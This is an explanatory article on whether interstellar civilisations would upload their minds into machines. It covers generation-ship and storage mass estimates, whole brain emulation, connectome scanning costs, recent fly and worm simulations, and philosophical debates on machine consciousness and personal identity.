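# Would a spacefaring civilisation upload its minds into machines, and how would that change interstellar expansion?

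## What is being asked, and what is mind uploading?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, which would then run it. Some writers on space travel and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence expect that any civilisation capable of interstellar travel, human or alien, will move its minds into machines. Starship design depends heavily on whether they are right, because software does not need air, farms or gravity.

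Living passengers need all of these. In 2025 the Initiative for Interstellar Studies (i4is) announced the results of a competition to design a generation ship, whose passengers have children on board so that their descendants can arrive. The brief asked for a habitat that could support about 1,000 people over a 250-year voyage. The winning entry, Chrysalis, is a cylinder 58 kilometres long. According to Live Science's *Proposed spacecraft could carry up to 2,400 people on a one-way trip*, it has room for 2,400 people, though its designers plan for about 1,500, and it would take some 400 years to reach Proxima Centauri b, a planet of the nearest star. It has forests, schools and hospitals, and the first families would spend 70 to 80 years in Antarctica getting used to isolation. The contest concentrated on the habitat and its people and mostly left propulsion aside (Davies 2025, *Project Hyperion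 Competition Results*), so the 400-year travel time is a guess. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) points out that nobody has an engine for such a ship, or a sealed ecosystem that has fed a crew for much more than a year.

The same 2,400 people would take up far less mass as stored data. Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, puts one human brain at about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, so 2,400 would come to 2.4 exabytes. That would fill about 80,000 large present-day hard disks of 30 terabytes each, weighing a little under 60 tonnes in total. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, puts the ship needed for living travellers at around 100 tonnes per person, so the disks for all 2,400 people would weigh less than the ship mass needed for one living traveller.

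That comparison relies on a round number, Hippke's petabyte, and leaves out the equipment needed to run a mind rather than just store it. Hein estimated that a machine able to run a single human-level mind, with the computers, solar cells and radiators he expected around 2050, would weigh about 260 tonnes, which is more than the living passenger needs. His probe avoids this by storing its mind during the cruise and running it only after arrival, close to the star, where power is plentiful.

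*World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) ranked five ways of getting people to another star on seven criteria. Very large generation ships came last on mass, trip time, energy and development cost. A ship of digital minds did no better than a ship of frozen embryos on any of those four. Its big advantage was in carrying knowledge, since embryos arrive knowing nothing. The digital ship came joint last on maturity because the technology does not exist.

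### What counts as an upload

An *upload* is a mind that has been copied in this way and now runs, or is stored, on a machine. The main proposed method is *whole brain emulation*. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning one brain in fine detail, then building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The method requires a complete enough list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but it does not require understanding how the brain produces thought.

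Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a system from simulating it. They treat a system as a state x that changes by a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)), where I is the input. A second system, with its own state X and rule F, *simulates* the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation of a brain must therefore reproduce how the brain produces its outputs, as well as the outputs themselves.

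No copy of a brain could pass even the weaker test if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an upload would do something the person might have done, though not exactly what the person went on to do.

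*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but it is a simulation. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A chatbot built from somebody's letters and messages is therefore not an upload, however convincing the family finds it. Emulation is still a long way off. By late 2025, complete wiring diagrams existed only for animals as small as worms and fruit flies.

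An upload must also reproduce a particular person's mind. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a *mind emulation*, which is detailed enough to produce a mind, from a *person emulation*, which reproduces a particular one. Software built from an average of many scanned brains might think well without being an upload of anyone.

*AI built from scratch* is machine intelligence that is not a copy of any biological brain. Hein classifies probes by the kind of mind they could carry, and puts the "whole brain emulation probe" and the "from scratch" probe in separate classes. Today's language models belong with the AIs built from scratch because, although they learned from human writing, nobody copied the mechanism of a brain to make them. A mind's *substrate* is the physical material it runs on, and both uploads and AIs built from scratch run on a substrate other than living neurons. A *postbiological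 civilisation* is one in which machines of either kind do most of the thinking.

### Where the question came from

The British philosopher Olaf Stapledon set the scale of the discussion in two novels, *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937), which follow minds and cultures as they change over cosmic time.

Astronomers came to the subject separately, through the *Fermi paradox*. It grew out of a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, and Hippke cites estimates that a civilisation could send probes to every star in it within one to a hundred million years. Yet nobody has seen any sign that one has done so.

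In 1960 another physicist, Freeman Dyson, proposed that an advanced civilisation might capture most of its star's light by surrounding the star with a swarm of collectors, now called a *Dyson sphere*. Four years later the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev graded civilisations by the power they use, on what is now called the *Kardashev scale*. *Transhumanism in a cosmic perspective* (Larrey and Puleio, 2022) gives the levels as about 4 × 10¹² watts for Type I (a planet's worth, close to what humanity used at the time), 4 × 10²⁶ watts for Type II (a star's whole output) and 4 × 10³⁷ watts for Type III (a galaxy's). The scale matters for uploads because computing takes energy, and a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat, the Landauer limit, for each bit it erases.

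The idea of machine minds entered the astronomers' debate in 1966, when Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway warned in *Intelligence in the Universe* that a society that builds highly intelligent automata must expect them to take control.

In the 1980s the physicist Frank Tipler sharpened Fermi's question with the *self-replicating probe*, a spacecraft that uses material at its destination to build copies of itself and other machinery. If every probe made two more, 38 rounds of copying would produce enough for each of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars to have one. Tipler concluded that nobody is out there to send such probes, because none are here. He and John Barrow also described how people might move their minds into machines and send them to other stars.

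In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring replace it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to have their brains scanned and live on as software.

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick then combined the two literatures in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). He argued that most intelligence in the universe, if there is much of it, is probably no longer biological, because a society able to increase its intelligence will do so.

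### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Moravec and Kurzweil both predict that machines will end up in charge. The difference between their predictions doesn't affect whether aliens will be made of flesh, but it matters a lot for whether they will upload. Any sort of machine intelligence could end up doing most of the thinking and travelling, whereas uploading requires copying the minds of particular living people or aliens.

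A civilisation could build AIs from scratch, launch them, and then die out, so that machines succeeded it without anyone having uploaded. Or five thousand people from a world of ten billion could upload themselves and leave as settlers, which would make every colony postbiological while the home world remained biological. In Tipler's early argument, intelligent probes fill the galaxy while their biological makers stay in control.

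Dick's argument supports the first claim much better than the second. If societies keep raising their intelligence, and machines allow more of it than brains do, then machines come to dominate. That doesn't require anybody's memories or personality to be carried over into the machines. A strong case for AI built from scratch can even be a case against uploading, because a ship with a capable artificial crew has less need of a copied one. What the travellers want would also be an open question, because an AI built from scratch has whatever motives its makers managed to give it, while an upload starts with the motives of the person it copies, at least until somebody edits it.

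### Six steps, and what happens when you multiply them

The astronomer Frank Drake handled a similar tangle in 1961 by writing the number of civilisations that might be sending signals as a product of separate factors, from the rate at which stars form to the lifetime of a technological society. Larrey and Puleio call the result an organised quantification of ignorance, which seems fair, and it is useful for the same reason. The claim that a spacefaring civilisation would upload itself splits into six steps:

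1. Uploading is possible: a scan can capture what matters in a brain, and a machine can run it as a mind.
2. It is affordable, in energy and hardware, for more than a handful of people.
3. The society wants it, or at least permits it.
4. It arrives before travel to the stars does.
5. AI built from scratch does not overtake it and make it pointless.
6. Enough of the society takes part to change how that society lives and spreads.

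Suppose that each of the six steps has an 80% chance of holding. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 90% a step it would be 53%, and at 50% under 2%. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, but they show that a person can find every step likely and still have to conclude that the whole story probably fails.

The remaining 74% includes cases where AI built from scratch overtakes uploading, and the civilisation may well be postbiological anyway. It also includes cases where star travel comes first, so living crews go out and their descendants may upload later. The 74% is therefore not the chance that living crews set out in generation ships.

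Multiplying like this is only legitimate if each 80% is the chance of that step *given that the earlier ones have held*, a condition people tend to forget. The steps are not independent. If a fairly coarse model of the brain is enough, uploading is both easier to achieve and less expensive to run, and the lower cost makes it more likely that many people take part. Other links run the opposite way, because advanced AI could solve the scanning and modelling problems that hold uploading back but also make uploading unnecessary.

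This can matter a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all civilisations live under favourable conditions, where each step has a 98% chance, and half under unfavourable ones, where each has a 62% chance. On average, every step still has an 80% chance. But the chance of all six succeeding is now 47%, rather than the 26% it would be if the steps were independent, because the successes fall mostly to the same civilisations. Six steps that each succeed 80% of the time could all succeed together as often as 80% of the time, or never, since five steps that each fail a fifth of the time would account for every case if their failures never overlapped.

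The answer also depends on whether the question is about us or about aliens. For us, only humanity's own chance of uploading matters, but a single uploading civilisation could be enough for the Fermi paradox, so there the relevant figure is the chance that at least one exists. If ten civilisations each had an independent 26% chance, that figure would be about 95%. The chances are probably not fully independent, because whether a brain's workings can run as a mind on a machine depends largely on physics and on what minds are, which would be much the same everywhere, even though wants and politics can differ between planets. If that first step holds or fails for all ten together and only the other five vary independently, the chance that at least one uploads drops to about 78%.

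## Can a brain be copied into a computer?

Nobody has yet copied a brain into a computer, not even a worm's. Emulating a brain requires a record of that brain's structure, especially which neurons (nerve cells) connect to which. It also requires the rules by which neurons respond to one another and change with experience, because a computer can't simulate the brain's activity from its structure alone. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion *synapses*, the contacts through which neurons pass signals to one another.

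Wiring differs from person to person, so every upload needs its own scan. The rules are probably much the same in all human brains, so researchers might only have to work them out once.

### Scanning one brain

A scan good enough for emulation destroys the brain. The scan has to show details of 10 to 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and the hospital scanners used on living brains are thousands of times too coarse.

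The brain must first be chemically fixed, because it starts to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply. Technicians wash out the blood and pump in chemicals that bind the proteins in place. In 2026 a team at Nectome, an American brain-preservation company, tried this on pigs. They had to start within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping, and the procedure failed at around 18 minutes. In the brains preserved in time, according to Future Timeline (2026), electron microscopes showed clear synapses, and the team could follow the branches of neurons through three-dimensional images. They recovered no brain activity or memories.

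Fixing also rules out ordinary revival. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* states that the chemicals leave the brain irreversibly dead, so scanning and emulation would be the only way back. Some people are willing to take that chance. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join Nectome's waiting list. Costandi (2026) points out in *Afterlife* that the company still does not provide the service.

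Most deaths leave the brain much harder to preserve than a planned experiment on a pig does. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a 2026 forum post, describes a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before his legal death and then lay cold for three hours before preservation began. Samples of the brain had shrunk severely, though microscopists could still identify synapses. That is encouraging, but a scan must also establish which two neurons each synapse joins, which is harder than spotting the synapse.

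Once a brain has been fixed, the established method is to cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A brain 15 centimetres long, cut at 30 nanometres, would give five million slices. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years, and cost $200–300 million. By the brain volumes that Zanichelli and colleagues use, a human brain is almost 3,000 times larger, so at the same speed it would take close to 300,000 microscope-years, or 10,000 microscopes running for nearly 30 years. A 2026 forum post, written with AI help, uses slightly more favourable figures and gives a total of 190,000 microscope-years and a cost of around $100 billion.

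The images would take up between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes, and a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. Nearly all of that data would be unnecessary once the wiring had been extracted. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of where each of 170 trillion synapses leads would fill about 0.8 petabytes, close to Hippke's round figure of one petabyte per brain. The images are about three million times larger than that list.

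*Expansion microscopy* avoids the need for an electron microscope by soaking brain tissue in a polymer, much like the absorbent material in nappies, that swells it to as much as twenty times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes cannot make out anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, but at twentyfold expansion they can resolve details that were originally about 10 nanometres across. Dyes can also light up particular proteins in the swollen tissue, whereas an electron microscope produces only greyscale images in which different kinds of neuron can look alike. The method is still slow. The AI-assisted forum post estimates that imaging a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years with current optics. That could fall to about 16,000, at a cost of perhaps $4 billion, if expansion were combined with faster existing microscopes, but nobody has yet done this because those microscopes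 do not see finely enough.

The next step is tracing, in which software follows each neuron from image to image. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Schons puts this work at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. If a human neuron took 40 hours, checking all 86 billion would take about 3.4 trillion hours, roughly half a year's work for every employed person on Earth. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts the human effort about eightyfold, but checking would still occupy more than 20 million people for a year. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so that a computer can match up stray pieces.

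The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm map, finished in 1986, to around $100 in recent projects on small animals. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. Bringing that down to a billion dollars would require a price of about one cent per neuron. Schons thinks the first human wiring diagram might cost $100 billion at current equipment prices if computers take over nearly all of the checking. His estimate for the first complete human emulation is lower, at tens of billions, so he must be counting on cheaper microscopes and storage.

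### Learning the rules

Most large models use a very simple neuron. Its voltage v leaks back towards a resting value v₀ and moves up or down with the input g that it receives:

τ · dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here τ, about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage v leaks. When v climbs from its resting −52 millivolts to −45, the neuron fires a spike and v drops back. The spike changes the input g of every neuron downstream by W = ±n × w, where n is the number of synapses the scan found between the two neurons and w is one constant for the whole brain. The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them.

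This crude recipe works better than one might expect. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate a whole fly brain in 2024, tuning only w. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions Shiu's team tested against experiments were correct. Most of these predictions were about feeding and grooming.

In Shiu's model n and w never change. An emulation whose connections stay fixed is *frozen*. In a living brain, synapses strengthen and weaken within seconds as they work, lasting changes build up over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new connections and lose old ones over days and weeks.

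A frozen copy of a person might, if all else went well, recognise a face, answer a question and describe its childhood, because the connections it started with already hold its old memories, but it could not form new memories. The closest human parallel is Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. A frozen upload would probably do worse, since Molaison could still learn new hand skills, and even following a conversation may depend on synapses changing from one second to the next. According to the forum post, such a copy would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is too short to be of much use in settling another planet.

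The slow learning rules are harder to find than the fast ones because they depend on more of the cell's chemistry. A zebrafish larva, for instance, can't learn to ignore a harmless fright over the long term unless its neurons make new proteins. The slow rules are also very hard to observe, because finding them requires knowing what happened to a synapse over hours or days and how it changed, while a fine enough scan shows each synapse only once, in a dead brain. Recordings from living brains can't yet supply that history, since the animal's lifespan is 100 to 1,000 times longer than even the longest recording.

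Researchers know some learning rules in outline. In the fly's mushroom body, a region that links odours to good or bad associations, the chemical dopamine weakens particular synapses. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put that rule into a simulated fly, which then turned away from an odour it had previously approached. But they first had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of the strength implied by the wiring, so that the fly would learn about one odour and not all of them. Without this change, any odour activated 68% of the cells that encode odours, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. The rule also covers only one set of synapses, in a brain with well under a millionth as many connections as a human's.

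An emulation with slightly wrong rules might in one way be worse than one with none, because the damage would be harder to see. Sedatives and lost sleep both disturb memory, so learning is evidently sensitive to chemistry. The forum post compares an emulation with slightly wrong rules to someone on a long course of a drug, whose learning, moods and personality gradually shift while they remain recognisable.

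### From worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed five animals in 2025. Their figures, with Schons's for the number of mouse neurons, give this picture:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped to the synapse | Neurons recorded together, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing still under correction | Over 70,000, about once a second |
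| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Those in the top third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.00007%, mostly uncorrected | Tiny patches, in hospital patients |

Sceptics often cite the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 300 neurons and still has no faithful emulation, although its wiring has been public since 1986. The best attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the neurons in detail and moves in a realistic zigzag. Schons blames a shortage of data on what the neurons do, because a crawling worm bends into loops and swings its head too fast for anyone to keep track of every cell. That is fair, but the sceptics have stronger evidence. Researchers stimulated the worm's neurons individually and measured how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often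 took routes that the wiring did not predict, partly because neurons release chemicals that act outside the synapses. So the wiring alone isn't enough to emulate a worm. Nobody knows whether wiring plus chemistry would be enough, because nobody has collected both for a whole animal.

Most of the recent progress has been in flies. Researchers now have complete maps of the brain and nerve cord of one female (known as BANC) and one male (Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*). In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues ran the female's map as a network of 172,433 neurons, kept the settings Shiu's group had published, and connected it to a simulated body. The simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. When they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18%. The wiring alone seemed to be enough to guide the fly to food.

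A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt that set-up in *The cyborg fly* and found that the steering came from a rule Minnick and colleagues had placed between the network and the legs. The rule slowed the legs on the side where the odour was stronger, and the network supplied only one number, a measure of how attractive the odour was. With the rule switched off, the rebuilt fly reached an average of 1.9 of 32 sources, no better than wandering at random. With the rule on and the number fixed at 1, a fly with shuffled wiring did about as well as one with real wiring (22.9 sources against 23.5). The rebuilt fly with real wiring and the rule working normally reached only 71% of the sources, against the original's 95%, but it is hard to see how that gap could support the claim about wiring.

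Muñoz Arias also ran the male and female maps in bodies to see what they could do without such help. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis, and a leg pushed back when something pushed it. Neither fly could walk on six legs or stay upright in the air until an engineered controller took over those tasks. Real flies also extend the proboscis when they stand on sugar, but in the model the signal from the feet never arrived, even though the wiring along that path is complete. The number of synapses is evidently a poor guide to their strength. Minnick and colleagues had a related problem with the fly's escape reflex, which relies on direct electrical junctions between neurons. The map leaves these out, and the reflex worked only after the researchers added a connection by hand.

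Researchers have so far mapped only pieces of the mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028 and to prepare for a complete map by 2033. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. The simulation was more a test of the computers than a model of anyone's brain, because the team inferred the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron around 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

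Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a fish larva within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human in the late 2040s, though he allows 20 to 50 more years for the human. He also expects the early emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. That would make them mind emulations at most, and he gives no date for uploading a particular person.

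### How much detail is enough?

All these estimates assume that it is enough to model neurons, synapses and a modest amount of chemistry. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom sorted emulations into eleven levels of detail, from a handful of functional modules to the quantum behaviour of single molecules. Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought an intermediate level would be enough, between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals in each part of the cell. A few thought an emulation might have to follow the states of individual proteins, at least at first. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question open and say that only experiments can settle it.

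The case for recording molecules has grown stronger since. The worm, with its 300 neurons, has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals, and biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Schons concedes that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels. Expansion microscopy can currently manage about 20 in one sample, by staining it repeatedly. If a neuron's type determined its molecules, a scan would need only enough labels to tell the types apart, and researchers could fill in the rest from studies of other brains. But if each synapse holds its own molecular record of what has happened to it, that shortcut fails, and the scan has to read all 170 trillion synapses individually.

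Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and people wake from this with their memories. This is some evidence that long-term memory is stored in something more durable than ongoing activity, so a scan of a chemically preserved brain might capture it. Memories could still be stored in molecules as much as in the wiring between neurons.

### Brains on other worlds

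Most of these dates and prices would not matter to another civilisation, such as one that had been travelling between stars for ten thousand years. The question is whether anything makes copying a brain impossible for it, and most of the obstacles here are matters of cost and time. Even needing molecular detail would mostly add to both. Scanning at one nanometre instead of ten would multiply both the data and the imaging by a thousand, to some 300 million microscope-years at today's pace. That is impractical now, but the cost of mapping a neuron has already fallen 165-fold in about forty years.

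If a mind depended on a delicate quantum state in the brain, no scanner could ever copy it, because physics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Few neuroscientists think minds depend on such states. Learning rules that act over decades are a lesser obstacle, but checking them would take decades, however good the equipment. That delay would hardly matter to an old civilisation, though it could hold up one just starting to launch starships.

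Alien brains might also be easier or harder to copy than ours. Researchers can record most of a zebrafish larva's neurons at once largely because the animal is transparent, and a species with transparent heads would find it much easier to learn how its own brain works. A species whose brain signals mainly through drifting chemicals, as the worm's seems to do in part, would learn much less from a wiring diagram and would have to solve the molecular problem from the start.

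## Would an uploaded mind be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Even if the scan and the model both work, and the upload talks, remembers and makes jokes just as the person did, anyone considering uploading would still want to know whether the upload is *conscious*. To be conscious means that it feels like something to be you, as it does for a person and presumably doesn't for a stone. They would also want to know whether the upload is the same person who was scanned or somebody new with that person's memories. The philosopher David Chalmers treats these questions separately in *Mind Uploading* (2014) because the answers can differ. An upload could be conscious and still be a different person from the original, just as identical twins are both conscious but are different people.

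### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

On consciousness, Chalmers sides with the *functionalists*, who hold that it depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever material those parts consist of. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. The main argument for the functionalist side comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, where he imagines surgeons swapping a person's neurons for silicon chips. Each chip takes in the same signals as the neuron it replaces and sends out the same signals in response. He starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show:

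1. Suppose that a brain made entirely of such chips, matching the original neuron for neuron, is not conscious.
2. A long series of intermediate brains then connects the person to the chip brain, each with one more chip than the last. They all behave identically, because every chip does its neuron's job.
3. The person is conscious and the chip brain is not, so somewhere along the series consciousness either stops suddenly or fades away.
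4. If it stopped suddenly, one neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none. A finer series could narrow that down to a few molecules, and no known law of nature has a jump like that in it.
5. If it faded, some brains in the middle would have dim, impoverished experiences while their owners sincerely described vivid ones. Rational people are not normally so wrong about what they are feeling.
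6. Both options are very hard to believe, so the chip brain is probably conscious after all.

The argument depends most on its fifth step. To illustrate it, Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is half chips, watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink, and he complains about noise that he barely hears. Some blind patients wrongly insist that they can see, but their reasoning is damaged, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's.

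The philosopher John Searle suggested that the patient might know what was happening. He would feel himself going blind and want to shout it out, but hear his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could account for this panic, because his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway and the chips are copying the rest.

A better objection appeals to vagueness. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, relies partly on the idea that consciousness, like baldness, has blurred edges, so no single neuron need mark the point where it ends. Chalmers can accept this, because his objection is about what the brains in the middle of the series experience. Vagueness helps only if there is no definite fact about what those brains experience, and therefore nothing definite for Joe to get wrong. That position is strange,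 but perhaps no stranger than the alternatives.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only chips wired together like a brain, and most plans for uploading involve software on an ordinary computer. Chalmers extends it by imagining tiny workers in place of the neurons. One worker takes over a neighbour's duties, keeping written notes on the state of each part, then takes over another's, until it does everything. A computer runs a model of the brain in much the same way, with a few processors working through a large memory. The most serious objections concern whether the brain's organisation survives that last change.

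### What a machine might lack

Searle's best-known objection is that simulating something does not produce it, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In 1980 he applied this to a program that reproduces every firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is very similar to whole brain emulation. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese operating a system of water pipes, with one joint for each synapse. The man follows instructions about which valves to turn, and correct Chinese answers come out at the far end, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concluded that brains have causal powers that no program can supply by itself, though he allowed that a machine with the same powers might think.

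The comparison with a simulated rainstorm is weaker than it seems, because simulation preserves some properties. As Chalmers points out, a simulated computer is a computer. The comparison assumes that consciousness is more like wetness than like computing, which is the point in dispute.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify what a machine would have to share with a brain. Its internal states must affect what it does next, and interfering with any of them must have the same consequences as interfering with the matching state in the brain. A film of a brain fails this test, as does a giant table of ready-made answers. A stored wiring diagram also fails, so an upload in storage on a starship would experience nothing until somebody ran it. If a running machine passes, a critic has to name what is still missing. Kanai and Ma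 prove that such a machine would share the brain's consciousness if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, so the difficult question is whether consciousness does depend only on this organisation.

Every real upload would differ slightly from the original brain. If differences in experience are at most proportional to differences in organisation, then an upload whose organisation differs from the brain's by less than ε has experiences that differ by less than L × ε, where L is a constant. But nobody knows how big L is. If it is very large, the small errors in learning rules that worry neuroscientists could affect what an upload feels as well as what it remembers.

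According to *integrated information theory* (IIT), devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, an uploaded mind would lack something that consciousness requires. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, identify consciousness with a physical system's power to shape its own past and future states, counting only the power that belongs to the whole and is lost when the system is divided into parts. The amount is called Φ (phi). This explains why patients who lose most of the cerebellum, at the back of the head, walk and speak badly but report no loss of consciousness, even though it contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so its Φ is low, while the cortex is much more interconnected.

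On this theory, consciousness depends on the physical machine, whatever software it runs. Each transistor in an ordinary computer connects to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine amounts to a vast number of tiny units, each with next to no experience, even if its software modelled every synapse in a person's brain. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through examples built from simple on-off units, in which a basic computer perfectly simulated another system. By IIT's rules, the two did not have the same experience, regardless of what the simulated system was doing.

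IIT does not rule out silicon minds, though. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an artificial brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure closely resembled that of a natural one. Chalmers's patient might therefore stay conscious when chips replaced his neurons, and lose consciousness only when engineers moved him to an ordinary computer. His fourth step would not much trouble a believer in IIT either, because the theory allows sudden changes. Tononi and Koch expect that if surgeons gradually weakened the 200 million fibres joining the two halves of the brain, at some point a tiny further change would abruptly split one mind into two.

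The evidence for IIT comes from living brains. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the response is. The complexity drops in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in patients in a vegetative state, and it was high in every conscious person tested by 2015. This result is useful, but other theories could also predict it, and it doesn't test anything about computers. Critics called IIT untestable in an open letter, a claim Christof Koch dismisses as baloney in Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness*. Kanai and Ma ask why IIT's units should be transistors, when a pattern spread across many transistors might describe the machine's own workings better. They also doubt IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one scale, and they concede that the answer for simulated minds depends on whether that rule is true.

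In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He observes that an algorithm fixes only the order of its steps, whereas brains also have continuous electric fields, precise timing and chemicals that diffuse between cells, which a digital computer can only approximate. Metabolism, like digestion, requires particular materials. If consciousness depends on functions like these, running the right program will not be enough. He also thinks people expect conscious machines for poor reasons, such as assuming that intelligence and consciousness go together and wishing to escape death by uploading.

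Timing would matter a great deal to star travellers, since one attraction of uploading is that a machine can run a mind fast or slowly, or pause it for a century. If experience depends on timing, changing the clock speed might change the experience even though the computation stays the same.

Seth does not claim that conscious machines are impossible, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon. His argument is weakest where it moves from what brains do to what consciousness needs. For example, in Alex O'Connor's interview with him, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, he says that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation would have to include it. A functionalist can agree and add metabolism to the model. To rule out uploads, metabolism would have to matter to consciousness beyond its effects on what the brain's cells do, and Kanai and Ma ask how it could. Kleiner's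 *Defining Biological Naturalism* adds that most of the properties Seth lists may not be unique to living things, in which case engineers could build them into a machine.

A cautious civilisation could upload its minds to hardware that physically works like a brain, since on both IIT and Seth's view, ordinary computers are the riskiest place to put a mind.

### Copies and originals

Showing that an upload is conscious does not show that it is the same person as the original. The problem is clearest when the original survives. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves Dave unharmed, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave still has the house, the job and the friends, and most people would say he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy.

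Now suppose that the scan destroys the brain, as any scan good enough for emulation would at present. DigiDave is the same as he was in the case where BioDave survived. If he wasn't Dave then, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make him Dave, so destructive uploading looks like dying and leaving a copy behind.

One response is the *closest-continuer* view, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Dave is BioDave if BioDave is alive, and DigiDave if he isn't. That makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which many people find unacceptable. The view also has trouble if two ships each activate a copy of the same scan, because neither copy is closer to Dave than the other.

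Gradual replacement of neurons supports the opposite conclusion. Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. After one month he is surely still Dave, and the same seems true after each later month, so the fully artificial Dave at month 100 must be Dave too. Anyone who denies this must say either that he dies in a particular month or that he dies gradually, but people lose neurons all the time and we don't think this kills them. The surgeons could also do the whole replacement in hours, or even seconds. If a replacement taking a few seconds preserves Dave, it is hard to see why an instant one would not.

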